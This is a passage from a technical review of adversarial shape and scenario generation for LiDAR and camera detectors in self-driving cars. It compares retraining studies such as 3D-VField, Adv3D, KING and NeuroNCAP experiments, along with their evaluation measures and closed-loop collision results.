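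Neither defence used the couches or canoes in training, so they also test transfer. After either defence, each of the six kinds of cargo hid fewer cars when altered than it had hidden before the defence when plain. A plain object should hide no more cars than one optimised to hide them, so the defended detectors have probably improved on ordinary cargo too. Tu and colleagues could have confirmed this by testing the defended detectors on the plain objects. After either defence, the altered canoe still hid more cars than any other object, perhaps because it is 3.5 metres long and less like a compact lump than the others.

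On ordinary KITTI cars, average precision was 74.37 for the original detector, 74.92 after training with random lumps and 73.97 after adversarial training. Differences this small could come from the random starting weights, so it is unclear whether either kind of training helped or hurt.

Even the best defence left 5% to 19% of the cars vulnerable, and those figures are minimums because a longer search could find more effective shapes. The experiment also did not measure how well PIXOR detects real cars with real luggage. The same program generated the roof objects for both training and testing, so the detector may have learned patterns specific to that program's points as well as what cargo looks like.

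### Sliding points along the laser beams

3D-VField, by Lehner and colleagues in Munich, slides the recorded points of real cars along their laser beams. It fills a car-sized box with a grid of 1,656 small arrows, 20 centimetres apart, and fits the grid over each car. The two nearest arrows determine how far each point moves, up to a limit of 30 centimetres. Using two arrows keeps neighbouring points moving together, which leaves the car's surface fairly smooth.

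The program uses Tu and colleagues' loss to learn arrows that deform cars so that a fixed PointPillars gives them low scores. Unlike SHIFT3D's shapes, these arrows have to work on many cars at once. One grid for all cars works poorly, because cars seen from behind and cars seen from the side need arrows in different directions, which partly cancel out. Lehner and colleagues therefore sort the cars into 12 groups by the angle from which the sensor sees them, and learn six grids for each group.

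They then train a new detector from scratch with the usual settings, except that in each scene the program deforms one randomly chosen car with one of the six suitable grids. This adds no scenes or cars to the training data.

All the detectors were trained on KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car in Germany. They were tested on KITTI, on Waymo recordings from the United States, and on CrashD, a synthetic dataset that Lehner and colleagues built with a driving simulator that models crash damage. CrashD contains 46,936 cars in 15,340 scans. Half the cars have visible damage, and the other half are the same cars after repair, in the same places. This pairing separates the effect of damage from the effects of distance and viewing angle. The cars include 12 ordinary models and 7 rare ones, which are mostly old.

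The table shows average precision without and with the deformed cars. The required IoU was 0.7 on KITTI and CrashD and 0.5 on Waymo.

| Detector | KITTI | Waymo | CrashD: ordinary, intact | CrashD: ordinary, damaged | CrashD: rare, intact | CrashD: rare, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 77.1 → 77.1 | 40.9 → 44.6 | 65.2 → 68.0 | 43.7 → 52.9 | 34.1 → 43.4 | 22.5 → 30.4 |
| SECOND | 78.7 → 78.6 | 42.5 → 43.5 | 72.7 → 76.5 | 56.7 → 60.5 | 41.9 → 47.5 | 32.8 → 36.1 |
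| Part-A² | 79.2 → 79.3 | 49.8 → 56.1 | 83.1 → 88.8 | 63.3 → 73.8 | 74.0 → 81.1 | 52.3 → 61.3 |

Every detector improved on every test outside KITTI, although the search for arrows had used only PointPillars. Among ordinary cars, PointPillars and Part-A² improved more on damaged vehicles than on intact ones, as expected if training on deformed cars helps with damage. Among rare cars, only Part-A² did. SECOND gained 3.8 points on ordinary cars, whether damaged or not, and gained more on intact rare cars than on damaged ones. It seems to have improved at handling unfamiliar data in general, with little improvement specific to damage.

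Lehner and colleagues also tested the retrained PointPillars with a fresh attack of the same type, learning new arrows against it. The share of KITTI cars that the attack hid fell from 63.4% to 21.8%. It was still 60.0% when they had trained the detector on deformations without learned arrows.

### Better boxes more than fewer misses

According to the counts in Lehner and colleagues' supplement, a standard PointPillars does not miss most damaged old cars, although those precision figures might suggest that it does. The table totals these counts over all 46,936 CrashD cars.

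| IoU required for a hit | Missed cars, standard | Missed cars, 3D-VField | False boxes, standard | False boxes, 3D-VField |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 419 | 34 | 18,061 | 2,097 |
| 0.5 | 693 | 266 | 18,335 | 2,329 |
| 0.7 | 20,816 | 16,883 | 38,458 | 18,946 |

The standard detector put a box on 99% of the cars, and most of its failures at an IoU threshold of 0.7 were boxes that fitted badly. Retraining improved the fit for about 4,000 cars, removed most of the false boxes, and cut the number of cars it missed entirely from 419 to 34.

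The last of these matters most for a collision, and a reduction of more than 90% is impressive, but it concerns fewer than one car in a hundred, in scenes with only cars in an otherwise empty car park. Fewer false boxes would also help on a road, where a phantom car can make a vehicle brake for no reason, but a car park without trees, poles or walls has few of the things that usually cause false boxes.

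Another experiment supports the view that box fit was the main problem. Detectors trained on KITTI's German cars tend to draw boxes that are too small for American cars, which are larger on average. An earlier method, statistical normalisation, corrects for this by rescaling the training cars to the average size in the target data and then fine-tuning the detector. On Waymo, it raised the precision of PointPillars from 40.9 to 49.3, more than twice the gain from training on deformed cars, and the two methods together reached 51.3. On rare damaged cars in CrashD, precision was 48.2 with rescaling alone, 30.4 with deformation alone and 76.4 with both.

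Rescaling has an advantage because it uses information about the target data that 3D-VField does not. Even so, a company that knows the average size of cars in its next market can apply this simple correction first. The result of combining the two methods suggests that incorrect box sizes partly hide the benefit of training on deformed cars.

### Is the adversarial search necessary?

Random shapes produced most of the improvement from retraining on roof objects, but Lehner and colleagues got a different result for deformations. They compared 3D-VField with unlearned deformations and with four earlier adversarial methods, which move, add or remove points separately for each car. The second column gives the share of cars that each method hid from the standard detector, and the remaining columns give the precision of a PointPillars detector trained on that method's output.

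| Cars altered in training by | Cars hidden | KITTI | Waymo | CrashD: ordinary, intact | CrashD: rare, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard training) | – | 77.1 | 40.9 | 65.2 | 22.5 |
| Unlearned deformations | 10.1% | 76.4 | 41.6 | 62.9 | 21.8 |
| Moving points, iterative gradient | 95.9% | 76.9 | 39.9 | 58.7 | 23.7 |
| Moving points, Chamfer attack | 99.8% | 77.1 | 40.5 | 56.8 | 24.7 |
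| Adding points | 91.6% | 76.4 | 40.6 | 57.8 | 24.2 |
| Removing points | 86.1% | 76.9 | 40.3 | 66.5 | 28.1 |
| 3D-VField without its constraints | 97.7% | 76.8 | 41.0 | 60.4 | 27.6 |
| 3D-VField | 63.4% | 77.1 | 44.6 | 68.0 | 30.4 |

The strongest attacks made poor training material. The Chamfer attack hid nearly every car from the detector, but training on the cars it produced lowered precision on intact ordinary cars by more than 8 points. Lehner and colleagues explain that such attacks distort a car until it is no longer recognisable, so the detector learns shapes it will never encounter. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that selecting training examples only for low scores favours hopeless cases. Attack success rate is therefore the wrong measure to maximise when generating objects for retraining.

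The unlearned deformations gave only a fifth of the gain on Waymo and none on CrashD. The rest of the gain may be partly due to larger deformations rather than to the search. The deformation vectors start at random values of at most 1 centimetre along each axis and can grow to 30 centimetres during learning. If the control used the starting values, the experiment compared slightly rough surfaces with dented ones. Smooth random dents of up to 30 centimetres would be a fairer control and, judging by the roof lumps, might work rather well.

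The Waymo gain may also be overstated. Lehner and colleagues tried several variants with fewer constraints, or with 1 or 360 groups of viewing angles instead of 12. These variants scored between 40.3 and 41.1 on Waymo, about the same as standard training, while the full method scored 44.6. If its settings were chosen because they scored best on Waymo itself, part of the 3.7-point advantage could be luck. The 6.3-point gain for Part-A² is evidence against pure luck, because that detector was not used to learn the arrows. The 1.1-point gain for SECOND is small enough that it might disappear if training were repeated with new starting weights.

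### People, bicycles and the sensor

Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2023), in *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions*, extended the method to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every LiDAR point a class such as "car", "person" or "road". IoU here compares sets of points instead of boxes, dividing the number of points that both the network and the human labeller assign to a class by the number that either assigns to it. The network, Cylinder3D, was trained on labelled KITTI recordings, and the deformations could change a point's reflected intensity as well as its position.

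Deforming cars in training raised the IoU for cars from 72.1% to 82.4% on Waymo and from 66.0% to 71.9% on nuScenes. Deforming people raised the IoU for people on Waymo from about 6.7% to 22.2%, but the network still mislabelled most of the points. On nuScenes, whose sensor has only 32 beams, the IoU for people rose from 0% to 0.17%.

The improvement on people may not have come from deforming people. When Lehner and colleagues deformed only cars, in a way that made the network confuse them with bicycles, the IoU for people on Waymo rose to 23.1%, slightly higher than when they deformed people. Leaving out intensity values was simpler and worked better than either. The two datasets come from different sensors that measure intensity differently, and a network trained without intensity reached 38.0% on people with no deformation. Adding deformed cars raised that to 52.7%. Most of the original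 failure on pedestrians therefore came from the change of sensor, so body shape was not the right thing to fix first.

Sliding points along their beams also can't add an umbrella or a box to a pedestrian, the changes that hid people from the detectors in the test-field trial described above. Those detectors had already been trained on real scans from the new sensor, but the scans may have included few or no people carrying objects, so the trial doesn't show whether training on such people would help.

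The search in *OBJVanish* combines 13 models of real objects, which could be used for a direct test. A team could retrain the detectors on people carrying ten of these objects, then test them with the other three and with participants not seen in training. If detection improved only for the ten familiar objects, the detectors would have learned those objects rather than the general idea that a person can carry something.

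### Recent alternatives to adversarial objects

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found that recent LiDAR detectors are as vulnerable to attack as older ones, despite higher accuracy on the usual benchmarks. Detectors that do not start from a fixed set of template boxes did poorly in their tests, and the researchers call for new training methods, especially for this type.

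Several groups have tried to improve detection of rare objects without attacking the detector. Lee and colleagues use general-purpose generative models to create a rare object in the camera image and the LiDAR scan together. Their system, VERIA, then discards results with the wrong meaning or geometry, and those that remain tend to match the statistics of real scans. An adversarial search does nearly the opposite, keeping the objects that the detector scores lowest. Lee and colleagues report better detection of rare classes on the nuScenes and Lyft datasets, both with LiDAR alone and with cameras added.

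*RareBoost3D* (Lin, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a synthetic LiDAR dataset with many more examples of rare classes. The team also added a training loss that pulls the network's internal features for a synthetic object towards those for real objects of the same class. With this loss, segmentation of real scans improved significantly. The loss directly addresses a weakness of the SHIFT3D pilot, because it discourages the network from treating synthetic cars as a separate category.

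The least demanding alternative to generating objects is to show the detector some of its existing training scenes more often than others, as *GA-EIRFS* does (Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues, 2026). It favors scenes that contain rare classes and in which the sensor recorded those classes well, with many points spread over much of the surface. In one run with the detector CenterPoint on nuScenes, mean average precision rose from 0.552 to 0.563, and average precision for bicycles rose from 0.306 to 0.359. Results improved in all four experiments, which used two detectors and two sets of random starting weights.

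Reshuffling existing data improved results on bicycles by 5 points, which is a useful baseline for judging generated objects. Generated objects take more work to produce and can introduce artefacts, so they should have to deliver a larger gain on real rare objects. Comparing published results won't show whether they do, because the studies used different detectors and datasets.

### What a convincing study would compare

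The table shows which of the necessary checks each of the main retraining studies included.

| Check | SHIFT3D | Tu and colleagues | 3D-VField |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training with unoptimised objects | No | Yes, random lumps | Yes, unlearned deformations |
| Test shapes absent from training | No, same five base cars | Yes, six kinds of cargo | Yes, CrashD vehicles |
| Fresh attack on the retrained detector | No | Yes | Yes |
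| Real rare objects | No | No | Real cars, but not chosen for rarity |
| Accuracy on ordinary traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate count of false boxes | No | No | Yes, on CrashD |

A better study would make several copies of one trained detector and train each for the same number of extra steps at the same learning rate, but on different data: unaltered inserted cars, randomly altered cars, cars from the adversarial search, or more of the real scenes that contain rare vehicles. Suppose the AUC on new hard cars rises by 0.032 after training on cars from the adversarial search and by 0.025 after the same amount of training on unaltered inserted cars. The search would then account for only 0.007 of the gain, and the rest would come from training on inserted cars of any kind.

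To test whether the detector has memorised shapes, the researchers could train it on hard versions of four base cars, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each car has been left out once. Streets in the test set should not appear in the training set. A stricter test would also change the generator, for example by training on SHIFT3D's cars and testing on deformed scans like those of 3D-VField.

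The fresh attack needs at least as many steps as the original one. With SHIFT3D's settings, 500 scenes at 40 steps each come to 20,000 detector runs per base car, so compute is hardly an obstacle. Adding a black-box search would also be wise, because retraining can flatten the gradients that a white-box search follows without improving the detector. The old objects remain useful as a regression test, but they cannot replace a new search. In *SABER*, for example, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the camera detector BEVDet on data of which 10% carried adversarial pixel noise, then tested it with an object optimised against the original BEVDet. Whatever the result, an attacker or an engineer could still optimise a new object against the fine-tuned model.

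None of the three studies tests its retrained detectors on real rare objects. Chen and colleagues could have done a modest version of this test in an afternoon, because the Waymo labels include every vehicle's dimensions. Splitting their ordinary test score by length and height would have shown whether detection improved more for unusually low or long vehicles than for the average vehicle.

Evaluations should also check whether a small gain could be due to chance. Suppose the test contains 500 real rare vehicles, and the retrained detector finds 30 that the original missed but misses 15 that the original found. The net gain is 15 vehicles, or 3 percentage points. Its standard error is about √(30 + 15), or 6.7 vehicles, so the gain is a little over twice its standard error and probably real. If the numbers were 20 and 15, the gain would be smaller than its standard error and could easily be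 due to chance. Repeating the training with several sets of random starting weights is just as important, as the two copies of PIXOR show.

### Learning the generator instead of the road

A detector can reduce its training error by learning shortcuts. If all the generated cars have perfectly smooth surfaces and no missing points, it can learn to recognise those traces without learning anything about low chassis or odd rooflines. Lehner and colleagues warn against training on CrashD because its scenes contain only cars and flat ground, so a detector could score well by calling everything that rises from the ground a car.

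The SHIFT3D pilot fits this explanation, since detection improved nearly as much for unaltered inserted cars as for the hard ones, while it hardly changed for ordinary traffic. The other two studies suggest that the gain is not purely artificial. Training on random lumps helped detectors recognize couches and tables, although the same renderer drew all of these objects. 3D-VField provides stronger evidence, because its detectors improved on real American cars that no generator had altered. Its deformed cars also keep the missing points and uneven surfaces of the original scans, which leaves fewer traces of the generator for detectors to learn.

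An easy check is to insert a wardrobe-sized box or a bush with the same program that inserts the cars. If the retrained detector calls it a car and the original did not, the detector has learned to recognize traces the program leaves. Another check is to replace real parked cars in a recording with computer models of the same shape and size. The scores should stay about the same. If retraining raises them only for the computer models, the gain will not carry over to the road.

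### What ordinary accuracy costs

Retraining can also improve detection of one kind of object at the expense of another, and the results depend heavily on how much of the data is altered. When Lehner and colleagues deformed one car per scene, PointPillars kept its precision of 77.1 on KITTI. Precision fell to 76.3 when they deformed half the cars in every scene, and to 59.3 when they deformed all of them, because the detector then never saw a normal car. Deforming more cars also lowered precision on rare damaged cars, from 30.4 with one deformed car per scene to 23.6 with half and 14.8 with all, compared with 22.5 after standard training. Allowing deformations of 40 or 60 centimetres instead of 30 lowered precision on KITTI by 1% and 1.7%, respectively.

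Retraining on a moderate amount of generated objects barely reduces average accuracy on ordinary traffic. None of the three teams lost more than half a point on its main measure, and random lumps and SHIFT3D's cars came with slight gains. These results therefore give little evidence of a fixed trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

An average can hide a serious loss in one class, however. In the segmentation experiments, training on deformed cars lowered the mean IoU over 19 classes on the original KITTI data only slightly, from 64.4% to 63.9%, but it lowered the IoU for bicycles from 47.2% to 33.4%. Because bicycles are only one of the 19 classes, their decline lowered the mean by just 0.7 points, and small gains in other classes offset part of that. The network may have learned to classify a wider range of shapes as cars, including some bicycles.

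Lehner and colleagues avoided this loss by instead deforming cars so that the network misclassified them as bicycles, then training it on those cars with the correct label. The network had to learn exactly where the two classes differ, and its IoU for bicycles rose to 54.3%. Its mean IoU fell further, to 62.8%, so a team that looked only at the mean would have chosen the version that is worse at recognising bicycles.

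## Closed-loop driving tests: from missed objects to near misses

All three retraining studies measured how well the detectors performed, but none tested how a car would drive using them. A missed object becomes dangerous only if the detector keeps missing it until the car is too close to stop.

### Stopping distance and runs of misses

If a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) detects a stationary vehicle ahead and starts to brake half a second later, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 26 metres to stop. It covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres afterwards.

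| Vehicle first detected at | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 35 m | Car stops 8.75 m short |
| 30 m | Car stops 3.75 m short |
| 25 m | Impact at 3.9 m/s |
| 20 m | Impact at 8.7 m/s |
| 15 m | Impact at 11.6 m/s |

At 35 metres and ten frames per second, the car can miss the vehicle in five more frames and still stop in time. If it first detects the vehicle at 26.25 metres, it stops just in time. If it misses one more frame and detects the vehicle at 24.75 metres, it hits it at 4.2 metres per second.

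The car takes one second, or ten frames, to get from 35 metres to 20. If the detector's recall is 50% and each miss is independent of the last, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. But a hard shape presents nearly the same outline to the sensor in every frame, so its misses tend to come together. In the extreme case, where the detector always misses half of all shapes and always finds the other half, the chance for a randomly chosen shape is 0.5. In an intermediate case, where 90% of misses are followed by another miss, it is about 0.19. Recall averaged over many scenes is 50% in all three cases, so it would help if researchers also reported the longest run of misses for each object.

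The effect of missed detections also depends on the tracker. Many trackers start a track only after several detections in a row, to filter out false boxes, and delete it only after several misses in a row. With independent misses and a recall of 50%, a tracker that requires four detections in a row takes 30 frames on average to start a track, during which the car covers 45 metres. With a recall of 90%, it takes about five frames. Scattered misses therefore mainly delay the start of a track, while a long run of misses can also end an existing one.

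### Measuring a near miss

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap to the other road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the example, TTC is 2.3 seconds when the gap is 35 metres and 1.3 seconds when it is 20 metres. Traffic researchers often count an encounter as a near miss if TTC drops below 1.5 seconds.

A related measure is the braking the car needs to avoid contact, which for a stationary obstacle is

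required deceleration = speed² / (2 × gap)

At 20 metres, the car needs to decelerate at 5.6 m/s² to stop in time, just within the 6 m/s² that its brakes can deliver. By the time the brakes act, the gap has shrunk to 12.5 metres and the required deceleration has risen to 9 m/s², which is more than they can deliver.

Time to collision (TTC) misses some dangerous situations. A car that follows a lorry at the same speed, 5 metres behind it, has an infinite TTC because the gap isn't closing. Time headway, the gap divided by the car's own speed, does show the danger. At 15 metres per second, it is only a third of a second. For crossing paths, researchers use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. If a pedestrian steps out of the lane 0.4 seconds before the car passes, the post-encroachment time is 0.4 seconds.

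Some studies instead measure jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. High jerk can be a sign of emergency braking, but it can also come from braking for an object that doesn't exist. A car that never detects the obstacle drives into it with almost no jerk until the impact. A simulator has to compute TTC from the true positions of the road users, because the car's software has no distance estimate for an object it has missed.

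### Odd shapes in front of a complete driving system

Waabi's *Adv3D* (2023) comes closest to linking an object's shape to how a car drives. The researchers rebuilt 100 recorded scenes from a US highway as 3D models and simulated the LiDAR data as the car drove through them. In each scene, they replaced the nearest vehicle ahead with one whose shape they could adjust. Three numbers set the shape through principal components of grids of signed distance values, and two more scaled the width and length.

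The LiDAR simulator and parts of the driving software provided no gradients, so the team used Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any untried shape z, the model gives an expected cost μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z), and the program next tries the shape with the highest

μ(z) + β σ(z)

with β = 1. The first term favours shapes similar to ones that have already caused trouble, and the second favours shapes unlike any tried before. Each search used 100 simulated drives.

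The cost combined errors from the whole system:

C = Σ_t ( detection_t + 0.1 · prediction_t + 0.5 · planning_t )

The detection term grows when correct boxes get lower scores or fit less well, and when false boxes get higher scores. The prediction term is the average distance between where the software expects other vehicles to go and where they actually go. The planning term adds the jerk and sideways acceleration of the planned path.

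The team tested two systems with the same planner. One draws boxes around vehicles, and the other predicts which parts of the road are occupied. The team also searched for shapes in open loop, with the car following its recorded path, and then put those shapes into the closed-loop simulation.

| System and shapes | Average precision | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
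| Boxes, original shapes | 88.2 | 0.194 | 0.331 |
| Boxes, shapes found in open loop | 88.3 | 0.207 | 0.337 |
| Boxes, shapes found in closed loop | 80.1 | 0.265 | 0.401 |
| Occupancy, original shapes | 83.1 | 0.263 | 0.315 |
| Occupancy, shapes found in open loop | 85.7 | 0.279 | 0.424 |
| Occupancy, shapes found in closed loop | 78.8 | 0.308 | 0.431 |

Shapes found in open loop barely affected the box-based system, and the Waabi team concludes that such attacks do not generalise well once the car can react. In the occupancy system, however, the open-loop shapes raised jerk almost as much as the closed-loop shapes did, even though they slightly improved precision. A shape can evidently make the car drive less smoothly without making a vehicle harder to detect.

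In a smaller experiment with ten scenes and the box-based system, the shapes that harmed detection most had little effect on driving. Shapes optimised only to harm detection lowered average precision from 88.7 to 69.6, but jerk rose only from 0.294 to 0.310 and sideways acceleration fell slightly. Shapes optimised only to disturb planning left average precision at 86.7 but raised jerk to 0.434.

In one other scene, the team tried all 746 vehicles in its library. The worst lowered average precision from 98.7 to 52.7, nearly as far as the optimised shape, which lowered it to 50.3. Jerk stayed at 0.090 with the worst library vehicle, even though precision had almost halved. Bayesian optimisation did use less computation, taking 19.6 GPU-hours instead of 146.6.

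These are comfort measurements, and the changes are small. Braking that builds to 3 m/s² over one second has a jerk of 3 m/s³, many times the averages in the table. An average over 100 scenes can stay low despite a few emergency stops, and the team shows a case where a tiny city car led the system to misjudge a vehicle behind it and brake hard. But the averages do not show how often this happened or whether any car came close to a collision.

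The Waabi researchers say they did not measure collisions because they left the movement of the other vehicles unchanged, and ordinary highway traffic rarely produces a crash. A search for collisions would also have had little to guide it if almost no shape led to one. They left retraining on the generated shapes to future work.

### Whether attacks survive tracking and planning

The most direct evidence on how detection failures turn into driving failures comes from tests of camera-based detection. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested stop signs with printed patterns designed to hide them. They filmed the signs on a real road at distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often four detectors missed them in each distance range. They then simulated a car driving towards a stop sign at 25 to 35 miles per hour and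 discarded its detections of the sign at those rates. The car's software included a tracker and a planner from Baidu's Apollo.

The attacks had average success rates between 5% and 71%, but the car stopped at the line in every run. Most of the misses happened too far from the sign to affect braking. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and one of the attacked detectors still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker registered it in time.

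Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to work from the distance where a detector normally first finds the sign to the distance where it is too late to brake. The car failed to stop at the line in about 70% of runs, up from zero. They made the same change to a T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians. Each figure below averages three detectors, with ten runs each.

| Speed | Collisions, original pattern | Collisions, redesigned pattern |
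|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7% | 57% |
| 30 mph | 53% | 93% |
| 35 mph | 80% | 97% |

With the original pattern, increasing the speed by 10 mph raised the collision rate from 7% to 80%. The comparison does not include runs with an ordinary T-shirt, so weak detectors may have caused some of the collisions at higher speeds.

The claim that earlier attacks have no effect on driving also depends on the car braking hard. At 35 miles per hour, one of the original stop-sign attacks never succeeded when the car braked at 6 m/s², but at 3.4 m/s² it succeeded in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another.

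It also depends on how the simulation produced the misses. The program discarded detections at random, independently in each frame. If a detector finds a sign in 90% of frames, the chance of six independent misses in a row is one in a million. On a real road, glare or a poor viewing angle could cause all six. Feeding the tracker the actual sequence of hits and misses from the videos would have preserved such runs of misses.

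Harm can also occur when detection looks almost perfect. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) built inputs that scored very highly on perception measures but still made two planners fail in CARLA. They found that these inputs were isolated, so small changes usually removed the failure. This suggests that a car would seldom meet one by chance.

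A more ordinary example is a bounding box in the wrong place. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies cars that share LiDAR data, one of which sends false data. In closed-loop CARLA tests, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, but the attack made it appear to be just outside. In four of ten runs the car braked late, and time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. In the worst case the car was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left, about 60 centimetres from contact. The 5-metre matching rule in the SHIFT3D tests would count a box displaced this way as a successful detection.

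Near-miss measures also appear in tests of end-to-end planners. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a printed patch raised the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for DiffusionDrive, a camera-based planner. The test used NAVSIM, in which other traffic does not react to the car, so it shows that the patch made the planner's plans more dangerous but does not show how a full drive would turn out.

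### Retraining on dangerous traffic

Several groups have retrained driving systems on generated hard scenarios and then counted crashes. These studies change how other road users move. Another vehicle may cut in or cross the test car's path, but it has an ordinary shape.

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, gave each attacking vehicle a steering and an acceleration command at every time step. A simple model of vehicle motion turned these commands into a path, and the search lowered the distance between the car and the closest attacker, averaged over the drive:

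cost = min_i (1/T) Σ_t d_t(car, attacker i)

Two further terms kept the attackers on the road and away from each other. The method computed gradients through the motion model but not the driving software or the renderer, so it also worked for systems without usable gradients. Its success rate in producing collisions was 20% higher than that of searches without gradients.

For retraining, Hanselmann and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a rule-based driver with full knowledge of the scene could find a safe path, and used that path as the correct answer. After fine-tuning on a mixture of these scenarios and ordinary traffic, the driving system had fewer collisions in new *KING* scenarios and in hand-designed ones. One of the two systems they attacked receives the true positions of all road users, so it has no detector that could miss an object.

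A fixed set of hard scenarios goes out of date as the system learns. In *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), the program therefore generates new ones throughout training. It takes a recorded scene, asks a traffic model for several paths that another vehicle might follow, and compares each with the paths that the car has recently driven in that scene. Path i receives the score

score_i = P_i Σ_j Q_j α^k

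where P_i is the probability of the other vehicle's path, Q_j is the weight of the car's recent path j, and k is the time step at which the two collide. Pairs that do not collide add nothing, and α, which is at most 1, gives less weight to late collisions.

Suppose the car has five recent paths with equal weights that add up to 1, and α is 1. An attacker path that has a probability of 0.3 and hits one of them scores 0.06, while one that has a probability of 0.1 and hits four scores 0.08. The program chooses the less likely path because the car currently handles it worse. Zhang and colleagues used 500 recorded Waymo scenes and report safer driving on scenes held back from training, both as recorded and with an attacker added.

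Two more recent studies measured how much training on generated scenarios reduces crashes. In *LLM-attacker* (2025), a language model picks which vehicles should attack. Training on the resulting scenarios roughly halved collisions compared with training on recordings alone, in both ordinary and dangerous scenes. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a driving system trained only on recordings crashed in 18.65% of ordinary scenarios and 40.31% of adversarial ones. Adding generated scenarios with a safe way out to the training lowered the rate in ordinary scenarios to 14.79%. Choosing scenarios by how much the system could learn from them gave a crash rate 26% lower than plain adversarial training did. These crash rates are useful for comparing methods but are far too high to describe a commercial car.

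An older result shows why it matters that the car has a safe way out. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares the effects of retraining a car against two kinds of hostile driver. Retraining against a driver that tried to force the car off the road reduced collisions, but retraining against one that simply tried to crash into it helped little, apparently because the car never learned how to recover. Similarly, the deformations that hid the most cars from LiDAR detectors made poor training material.

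Driving systems also tend to learn patterns specific to the generator used in their training. According to *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), systems usually do best in adversarial scenarios from that generator. For example, the system trained with *CAT* had the fewest collisions in *CAT*'s scenarios. *Adv-BMT* (2025) trains on equal numbers of recorded and generated collision scenes and includes unmodified Waymo scenes in its tests, which is one way to check whether gains extend beyond the generator's own scenarios.

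Some reported gains may be overstated because of how researchers choose the final model. *ScenePilot* (2026) evaluates versions saved at different points in training and reports the one with the lowest collision rate among those that complete a reasonable share of the route. Part of the gain could therefore be luck, which researchers could avoid by choosing the version on one set of scenarios and testing it on another.

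### Most simulated collisions followed a successful detection

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, asked whether DiffusionDrive, a camera-based driving system, had detected the vehicle it hit. They ran it in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that puts other vehicles on a collision course with the car and renders what the car's cameras would see. They counted a vehicle as detected if DiffusionDrive found it in at least half of the relevant observations between 5 and 35 metres. The table gives the share of all runs in each type of scenario.

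| Scenario | Detected, crash | Detected, no crash | Missed, crash | Missed, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Vehicle from the side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

In 95.9% of the crashes, the software had detected the other vehicle. Most runs that counted as misses ended safely, but the crash rate varied by scenario. When the other vehicle was stationary, no misses ended in a crash, perhaps because the software still detected the vehicle in a few frames, which can be enough to stop. With oncoming vehicles, about four in five misses ended in a crash, compared with 56% of runs in which the software detected the vehicle.

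This result concerns ordinary-looking vehicles that move dangerously. It is not evidence that a planner could cope with a vehicle whose shape hides it from the perception system until the last 15 metres.

Seyam and colleagues then retrained only the planning part of two systems, leaving perception unchanged. To find scenes for retraining, they copied each planner and fed the copy a map of the true vehicle positions instead of images. This let them use gradients to guide an attacking vehicle without computing them through a slow video renderer. They discarded the 15% of attacks that left no safe escape after a one-second reaction time, rendered 50 of the remaining scenes as video, and mixed them with ordinary driving data.

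They also fine-tuned on the same number of scenes from simpler methods. The table gives collision rates in NeuroNCAP. Except for the original systems, each rate is an average over three training runs.

| Scenes used for fine-tuning | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| The car recovers from a disturbed path | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
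| Close passes, not aimed at any planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks on the other planner in the table | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Simple scripted scenes produced almost two thirds of the improvement for SparseDrive but less than a fifth for DiffusionDrive, for which attacks on its own planner worked much better than anything else. Part of that advantage comes from better example responses. Giving the scripted scenes the same kind of computed escape path lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 34.3% to 30.8%. The remaining gap suggests that adversarial search can be worth the effort, but how much it adds varies between systems.

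Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, found an even larger difference between systems. They turned ordinary recordings into scenes with a vehicle on a collision course and fine-tuned two planners on 100 of them. In closed-loop tests in NeuroNCAP, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. UniAD had improved sharply in open-loop tests, where the average distance between its planned position three seconds ahead and the correct one fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0. As with the planner that Zhu and colleagues retrained, the open-loop score was a poor predictor of closed-loop driving.

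The collision rates of these two studies are not comparable. Before any retraining, SparseDrive's rate was 28.0% in one study and 52.7% in the other, on nominally the same benchmark. Theocharous and colleagues also chose their SparseDrive version after seeing that its closed-loop results peaked in the second round of training and then got worse, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

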